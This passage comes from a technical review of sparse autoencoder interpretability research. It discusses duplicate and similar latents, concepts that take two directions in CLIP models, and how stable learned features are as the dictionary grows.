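where $D_0$ is the true dictionary. Seventy random directions in 50 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.5. Even with $\nu$ as low as 0.2, the condition then allows only $k = 2$, yet distillation worked at $k = 3$. The condition is sufficient but evidently stricter than necessary.

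It also doesn't limit how similar surplus atoms can be to one another, so they may repeat. The proof guarantees that the best-fitting atom is close to some true atom, but it doesn't rule out that two copies of the same true atom both remain after the cut.

In the experiments, every true atom was equally common, so two copies of one atom would split its uses and each rank below the rest. But a language model's features vary widely in frequency. If two copies of a common feature each fire on 5% of inputs and a rare feature fires on 0.1%, keeping the most-used latents retains both copies and drops the rare feature.

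### Pruning afterwards or penalising during training

Pruning by usage is therefore unsuited to duplicates, but a researcher can merge them after training instead. Replacing two exact copies with one latent that sums their activations leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and for near copies the error is small. The researcher can also check what the latents do before merging them, whereas a training penalty acts before anyone knows whether a pair is redundant.

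Merging duplicates after training frees capacity too late, because the spare latent can't learn anything new unless training continues. A penalty during training at least gives the latent a chance to learn something else.

A duplicate latent is more likely to displace a true feature when the dictionary is smaller than the set of true features. Sulam and colleagues had at least as many learned atoms as true ones, so a spare atom did not have to displace anything. An SAE for a language model probably has far more features to represent than latents, so a duplicate there does displace something. Sulam and colleagues' result shows that surplus latents can be useful during training, which is an argument against forcing every latent to be distinct from the first step, but it doesn't show that a penalty on duplicates would have done worse on the same data.

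### Distinct features with similar directions

Penalties on similar directions are based on the assumption that true features are nearly perpendicular, but Dorrell derives which pairs an optimal dictionary can keep, and similar directions are often acceptable. Suppose two features are independent, and the second has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.1, so the condition given earlier requires $-\cos\theta$ to lie between −1 and 9. Every angle between the two directions is allowed, because $-\cos\theta$ is always between −1 and 1.

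Separating two features depends on whether each still varies over its full range when the other is absent. If at least one of the two is always active, similar directions become unstable, and training tends to mix the features. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on such data with various angles between the features, and the dictionaries separated the features in the cases where the condition predicted it. In an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Small, a check of about 3,700 frequently active latents found no pair that violated the condition on text like the SAE's training data.

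Separating two such features would make the dictionary worse. Suppose their true directions have a cosine of 0.5 and a penalty forces the two latents to a right angle, turning each by 15°. When only one feature is present, its latent reconstructs it with a squared error of 6.7%. The other latent can remove that error by firing at about a quarter of the feature's strength, but then it fires when its own feature is absent.

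Results from Lim and colleagues suggest that this risk is real. They found that crowded latents recurred most often across runs. Crowded latents and their matches also fired more consistently on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated. Crowding no longer predicted anything when they randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, so the effect doesn't come merely from dense packing. Close directions can also be legitimate when latents tile a curved feature.

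Latents can mix features even when every pair has low cosine similarity. Dorrell also derives when an optimal dictionary can leave a feature out. If "labrador" has no latent of its own and occurs only with "dog", the "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction, even when the two features are perpendicular.

### One concept with two directions

The opposite problem occurs when one concept has two directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied models such as CLIP, which place images and text in a shared space. The researchers trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for latents that fired on matching images and captions. An image latent and a text latent for "baseball" had an activation correlation of 0.67, but a cosine similarity of only 0.58. For "policeman", the cosine similarity was 0.50.

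Part of the gap may come from the SAEs, since SAEs trained separately on identical data don't learn exactly the same features. But Lee and colleagues also show that the known offset between image and text vectors in these models implies that some underlying directions differ.

A single SAE trained on both kinds of vector can reconstruct them better with two latents for baseball than with one. Merging the two into a latent that points halfway between them would lose $(1 - 0.58)/2 = 21\%$ of the feature's squared strength in each kind of vector. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are enough latents and the features are very sparse, the best reconstruction uses a separate latent for each direction.

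A cosine gate can't distinguish this pair from two unrelated concepts at the same angle. At a cosine of 0.58, C²R would apply 34% of the full penalty in either case. Activation similarity doesn't identify the pair either, because each input is either an image or a text. Only the pairing of images with captions shows that the two latents share a concept.

Lee and colleagues therefore leave the directions unchanged and match the latents after training by how they respond to paired inputs. With this matching, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for the best method that aligned latents during training. Matching after training also gave a lower reconstruction error (0.089 against 0.105), though it was slightly worse at classifying images (25.1% correct against 26.6%). For concepts like these, recording that two latents belong together works better overall than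 merging them.

### What a growing dictionary should keep

If true features exist, a larger dictionary should add new features without replacing those already found. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive this prediction from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a 2026 ICML abstract, calls it the stability principle.

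The theory assumes that a model's activations are sparse sums of $M$ atoms. It considers only dictionaries that satisfy the lower half of the RIP, $\lVert Dz\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert z\rVert$ for some fixed positive $\gamma$. This limits the cosine between any two latents to at most $1 - \gamma^2$, so the theory excludes exact duplicates.

If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the true dictionary is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that reconstructs everything exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some input. A dictionary of size $m$ that is too small for all the atoms still recovers atom $i$ if

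$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the atom's frequency, the atoms are in order of frequency, and $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe, in other words, if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has to leave out. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of atoms that grows only with $\sqrt{m}$.

Trained SAEs did much better than that. Peng and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The matching was one-to-one, so copies could not share a partner. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The matches across SAE sizes fit with the many "novel" latents that Leask and colleagues found in a larger SAE, since a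 larger dictionary can keep old latents and add new ones.

Peng and colleagues also expect large SAEs to recover both general and specific features, which seems to contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't keep both. But the two theories use different objectives. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, which rewards absorption. Peng and colleagues fix the number of latents that may be active, so using one fewer helps only if it makes room for another feature.

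In their results, the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words beginning with "ab" 96% of the time in the SAE with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. The dip at 2,048 latents disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest.

Similar directions also became rarer. Among latents for prefixes that begin with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest, without any penalty on similarity. Peng and colleagues attribute the similarity in the smaller SAE to "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms and therefore overlap. If they are right, the overlap comes from having too few latents or too few active ones, and pushing the directions apart doesn't address either cause. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes, because $k$ rose from 64 to 128 between those sizes.

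A latent that persists across SAE sizes can still be a mixture of features, as can one that agrees across runs. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent was 0.85 times the later "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. Its cosine with the later latent was about 0.85, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold and count as stable.
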